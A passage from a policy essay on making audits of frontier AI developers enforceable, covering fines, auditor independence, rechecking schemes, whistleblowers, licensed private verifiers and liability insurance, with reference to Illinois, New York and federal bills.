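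Developers can reduce this risk without refusing access. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. Gomez and colleagues add isolated workspaces and time limits. These precautions slow an auditor's work but keep the material inside the company.

The worry that publication would help rivals is harder to dismiss, because facts needed to judge the risk can also be dangerous to publish. For example, an estimate of how quickly a company's algorithms are improving would help the public judge how close AI is to automating its own development, but it might also show competitors which methods work. If competitors copied them, publication could speed up the race that the assessment was meant to warn about.

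But this is a reason to withhold details from competitors, not from evaluators or officials who must keep them secret. Bank examiners already have full access to models that the public never sees. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in METR's assessment but accepted them as necessary to get it published. He also backed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

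## What would make a frontier AI audit rule enforceable?

Regulators have improved audits of factories and accounting firms by changing who picks the auditor or by checking the auditor's work. There are fewer frontier AI developers, and they are richer and more secretive than most of those companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits of these developers. Its supporters call them a "handful of companies" in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. Some remedies become easier when a rule covers so few companies, but others become weaker.

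### Fines smaller than the cost of a delay

Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation. A developer counts as large if its yearly revenue is above $500 million, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. If a violation has a 10 percent chance of being detected, the expected fine is at most $100,000.

Fines of this size may still persuade developers to order an audit, because a missing report would be obvious. METR's work at Anthropic took about half a person-year (2.5 people for eleven weeks). If a full audit took ten times as much work and a person-year cost $400,000, it would cost about $2.1 million. A developer that skipped an audit would have to break the law in public, and it could save money the first time but probably not the second, when the maximum fine rises to $3 million.

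Hidden violations are harder to deter. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 10 percent, but the developer has promised to run a safety test that would delay the model by a month. The table compares the revenue lost to the delay with the fine for skipping the test, for two sizes of developer.

| | $500 million in yearly revenue | $20 billion in yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost in a month's delay | $4.2 million | $167 million |
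| Expected Illinois fine at a 10% chance of detection | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Fine needed to outweigh the delay at that chance | $42 million | $1.7 billion |
| Fine of 3% of yearly revenue | $15 million | $600 million |

On these assumptions, better detection alone would deter neither developer, because the delay would cost each more than the $1 million penalty, even if the state were certain to catch them. A fine of 3 percent of revenue, roughly the European Union's maximum, would lower the break-even chance of detection to about 28 percent for both. Audits and inspections could then deter violations by raising the chance of detection above that level.

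Fisher Phillips reports that when the governor signed the act, Illinois's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, said "one could argue that $3 million is not enough". The state could partly make up for the low maximum penalty by treating each skipped test or false statement as a separate violation. A developer also risks losing customers and staff if its conduct becomes public.

### Knowing whom the rule covers and what they promised

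New York City never had a list of the employers that owed a bias audit. Illinois's public register will solve that problem for famous companies, but the revenue test could let a less famous one escape. Brundage and colleagues note that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, may not prioritise selling their models. Such a developer could spend billions of dollars on training and still not count as large in Illinois.

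The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would narrow this gap by counting spending as well as sales. It would cover developers that, over three years, spent at least $1 billion on AI and had more than $50 million in revenue, so it would still not cover a developer with no revenue.

With so short a list, a regulator can examine every company instead of sampling them. It is harder to tell whether a developer has broken a promise in its own framework. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) quotes one commitment that begins "we may also solicit external expert input". If the developer consults no experts, an auditor can't call that a violation. The null compliance that researchers found among New York's employers could therefore also occur within a single company's framework.

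The Illinois rule rewards vagueness, because a developer that promises little can pass its audit more easily. An auditor can check a promise only if it names the test, the failing result and the deadline. NYU Stern suggests that the state's emergency agency publish guidance on what makes an audit adequate. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks themselves.

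The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May, takes a third approach. It would restore an audit requirement that, according to NYU Stern, was dropped from the state's RAISE Act during negotiations, and it would have the auditor report where a developer's framework is too unclear to check.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

In Gujarat, auditors became far more truthful when plants no longer chose or paid them and engineers rechecked their work. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors. The state could instead assign each auditor and pay a flat fee from a common fund. It already plans to divide its administrative costs among large developers, so it could collect audit fees the same way, although the legislature would have to amend the act.

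The case for doing this is stronger when auditors have few possible clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often see a threat to independence when one client supplies 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for five frontier developers would get an average of 20 percent of its fees from each.

An auditor with few clients also has less to lose from a scandal, and this loss is D in the earlier condition for an honest auditor (bD > K). In Gujarat, one audit team could work for up to 15 plants a year. If an exposed team would lose its 14 other clients, each worth K, any back-check rate above about 7 percent would keep it honest. An auditor with five frontier clients has only four others to lose, so the rate would have to be above 25 percent, which is higher than the 20 percent used in Gujarat.

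Assigning auditors lowers K, because a developer can't dismiss an auditor for an unfavorable report. But when few auditors are qualified, random assignment protects less than it did among Gujarat's factories, because a developer may already know every candidate and an auditor may hope to work for the developer later. The New York bill would let officials bar an auditor's staff from working for a developer for a period after the audit.

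Duflo and colleagues cautioned that their results might not apply to other industries. None of the American laws and bills for frontier developers would test whether the results apply to AI, because all of them let the developer choose its auditor. From 2029, the New York bill would limit that choice to accredited auditors. Brundage and colleagues did not recommend a particular way of paying auditors, since there is little evidence on the alternatives, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

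### Rechecking a fifth of the work

A state could recheck audits by choosing one of five developers at random each year and repeating its whole audit. Each developer would have a 33 percent chance of going five years without a recheck (0.8⁵). Alternatively, the state could retest part of every audit. If each audit covers 50 claims and five of them are false, retesting ten at random has a 69 percent chance of including at least one false claim.

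The two designs take about the same amount of testing, since repeating one audit and retesting ten claims at each of five developers both cover 50 claims. But a developer with five false claims faces a 20 percent chance of exposure each year under the first design and 69 percent under the second. The second design would require officials to have access to all five developers every year, which would add to the cost.

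If officials recognise only half of the false claims they retest, the chance of exposure falls from 69 to about 42 percent. If the developer has made only one false claim, even a perfect retest of ten claims has a 20 percent chance of finding it. Officials should therefore always retest the claims that matter most, such as whether the developer ran its tests for dangerous abilities, and choose the rest at random.

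Rechecks also require evidence that lasts. In Gujarat, engineers could return to the same chimney ten days later, but an AI developer may have replaced the model or deleted the logs by then. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. For that to be possible, the developer would have to keep the tested version of the model, the relevant logs and the first auditor's notes. Illinois lets developers stop auditors from taking notes away, but keeping a sealed set on the developer's premises would protect its secrets and still allow a recheck.

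### Inspectors, archives and whistleblowers

Illinois would need technical staff to do these rechecks. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has far fewer resources. A state that only rechecked audits could manage with less. Hiring 20 specialists at a total cost of $500,000 each would come to $10 million. Five developers could cover that by paying $2 million each, which is 0.4 percent of the smallest developer's revenue.

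Recruiting these specialists would be harder than paying for them, because developers compete for the same people. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. It could pay more than the government does and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. But it could still lose its independence, as the recent cuts and replacements at the accounting board show.

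A central archive of audit reports would cost very little, because Illinois officials will receive a redacted copy of every report and could post them all in one place. Illinois also requires developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments. Researchers could compare these summaries from year to year and notice, for example, that a developer had dropped a promise it had broken. The archive would not filter out false reports, so it would help most alongside rechecks.

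Whistleblowers can reveal what a developer would hide from both its auditor and the state. Illinois lets safety staff use the attorney general's existing Workplace Rights Hotline. Calls in New York City were misrouted, which is a good reason to test the Illinois hotline before anyone needs it.

Two features of AI companies may discourage reports. Safety teams are small, so managers may guess who complained, and many employees own shares in their company that could lose value in a scandal. A reward might help, since people who exposed corporate fraud were more likely to come forward if they stood to gain financially. The Illinois act doesn't offer one, and even if it paid 30 percent of the penalty, the reward for exposing a first violation would be at most $300,000. That may not make up for losing a career and the value of one's shares.

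### Licensed private verifiers

Some reformers want private bodies to take over more of the regulator's work. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the government decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a rule would cover.

For example, a government might want high confidence that AI models won't help terrorists make biological weapons. A panel of experts would license testing companies that could provide this confidence, and would review their methods as the threat changed. The companies would compete on cost and efficiency, but any that stopped meeting the government's safety goal would lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark argue that government agencies are badly placed to invent better tests, and that a profitable market would attract the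 money and engineers to do it.

The government can judge private regulators by outcomes only if it can observe those outcomes. A city can count self-driving car accidents, but catastrophes that happen once in decades are too rare to compare this way. Suppose developers under a strict private regulator have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a lax one have a 1 percent chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99 percent under the strict regulator and 90 percent under the lax one. Officials could learn very little from a clean record about which regulator was strict, so they would have to examine the regulators' methods instead.

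Hadfield and Clark recognise several of these difficulties. They write that two or three developers may be too few to support competing regulators, and that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the underfunded oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings. Governments would still need their own experts.

They also suggest that overseeing five or ten private regulators could be easier than overseeing 1,000 companies. That advantage disappears for frontier AI, where developers may not outnumber the private regulators.

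The FRONTIER Act would put a version of this idea into federal law. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the largest developers would have to use a licensed independent verification body at least every six months and give it timely access to unredacted materials. The bill's sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a workshop the non-profit held in February 2026 to develop such bodies, which it calls independent verification organizations.

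The bill gives verifiers an unusual reason to report problems. If a model they approved turns out not to meet the standard, they lose their licence, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This could also encourage verifiers to fill their reports with warnings to protect themselves.

The standard is hard to apply. Under it, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree about both the benefits and the risk, which would make it difficult to prove that either verifier had been too lenient.

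### Making insurers pay for mistakes

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that licensing will not keep private verifiers honest. Developers will shop for lenient ones, and a government able to police the verifiers would have little reason to outsource the work to them. Weil would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that overlooked a danger would have to pay for the harm, so it would have reason to look carefully. It could also insist on safety improvements before renewing a policy.

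Weil's main example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil argues that this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn. An AI agent that attacks another company harms someone who never chose to use it, so customers provide a weaker check.

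Insurance works less well for the largest risks. Suppose an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, but if the insurance policy pays out at most $10 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. The premium would therefore reflect about 1 percent of the total expected loss. Weil acknowledges this and proposes that insurers disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and that public oversight of the extreme risks continue.

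Weil also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear plant operators do after an accident. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another, and they understand the technology better than most outsiders. But they might also use the scheme to share commercial information or keep out new competitors.

Insurance addresses harm more directly than it addresses broken rules. An insurer loses nothing if a developer skips a promised test and no accident follows, though a careful insurer might still ask for the result. Developers also have a reason to hide bad news from insurers, as they might from auditors. Insurers have a financial reason to investigate, but they still need access to the developer's records.

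### State evaluation and internal audit

The European Union relies more on the state, since its AI Office can evaluate models itself and fine or restrict their developers. Officials who test a model don't need its developer to hire them again. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can recruit enough engineers or invent tests as quickly as private companies can. Those limits would matter less when officials recheck an auditor's work, which mostly requires repeating existing tests.

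Gomez, Buick and colleagues propose that developers set up internal audit teams. These employees are there all year, so they could notice a skipped test long before an outside auditor arrived and preserve the records that auditors and inspectors need. Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on their own, and the case of JPMorgan's model reviewers supports that view. An outside auditor could make internal audits more useful by asking what the team reported and what managers did about it.

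### Are there enough auditors?

Industry groups opposed the Illinois audits partly because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. A representative of the trade group TechNet told legislators that private companies would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to the Daily Herald.

The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), a column by two founders of an AI assurance company, describes a gap in expertise. Accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its own rules but have less experience with frontier models, while specialist evaluators understand the models but don't usually audit companies. The column also says the Illinois act bars evaluators that have research relationships with developers. This seems too strong, because the act forbids a financial interest and doesn't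 mention research. It is less clear whether free computing credits, which METR has accepted, would count as a financial interest.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that organizations specializing in frontier AI evaluation employ only a few hundred people in total. That is far too few if every AI company needs an audit, but probably enough if only five do. At the earlier guess of about five person-years per audit, five audits would take about 25 person-years. If there were 300 specialists and conflicts of interest ruled out two-thirds of them, the audits would occupy a quarter of the remaining 100 for a year. The most demanding audits would need more people, as well as methods that don't yet exist.

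NYU Stern replies to the industry groups that auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that Illinois requires them to check only whether a developer followed its own framework. Auditors can check this without first agreeing on how safe a model should be. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before audits become mandatory. If two auditors independently examined the same promises in that trial, their disagreements would show which promises were too vague to audit.

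A shortage of auditors could still produce bad audits if developers hired whoever was available. Illinois could begin by having auditors check a few important promises, then add more as they gained experience. It could also pair accountants with specialist evaluators, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

### Secrets, false assurance and the state's lack of expertise

The New York bill compromises on secrecy by letting the developer keep the full report but requiring it to let officials inspect an unredacted copy on request. The auditor, not the developer, would write the public summary and judge whether the redactions in the developer's other documents were lawful. Officials would have fewer secret files to protect but could still discover violations that a developer had hidden by redaction.

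A weak audit might also do harm because the public may take a pass as proof of safety. If a developer has a 20 percent chance of being in violation, and the audit passes every compliant developer and 80 percent of violators, a pass lowers that chance only to about 17 percent. Brundage and colleagues want every report to list what the auditor did not examine.

The government needs some expertise of its own to enforce an audit rule. If nobody in government can tell whether a retest confirmed a claim, officials must take the auditor's word as well as the developer's. Supporters of private audits argue that they are useful because the state lacks expertise, which is a good reason to let private specialists do most of the work. A small public team can still recheck some of it, since retesting ten claims is easier than auditing a whole company, and the state can borrow specialists to design the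 recheck.

### Where pollution and banking are poor guides

Gujarat's regulator could compare hundreds of plants under two audit systems. With five developers, it would be hard to separate the effect of better audits from differences between the companies, even in a careful experiment. Illinois would learn more by tracking how many retested claims are false, because five audits of 50 claims each would provide up to 250 claims to check.

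Pollution inspectors can agree on how much soot is in the air, and bank supervisors can eventually compare a predicted default rate with the actual one. Auditors of frontier AI can check whether a developer ran a test on time, but they have no accepted way to measure the chance of a catastrophe. The pollution and banking evidence therefore applies better to audits of a developer's conduct than to audits of its models' safety.

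Gujarat's pollution board can cut off a factory's electricity, and a bank supervisor can require more capital until a bank fixes its model, but Illinois's audit rule relies mainly on fines that a frontier developer could easily afford. A more useful penalty might be to stop the developer from releasing a model, or using it widely in-house, until it completes the test it skipped. Skipping the test would then save little time if officials found out quickly, but an audit nine months later would be too late.
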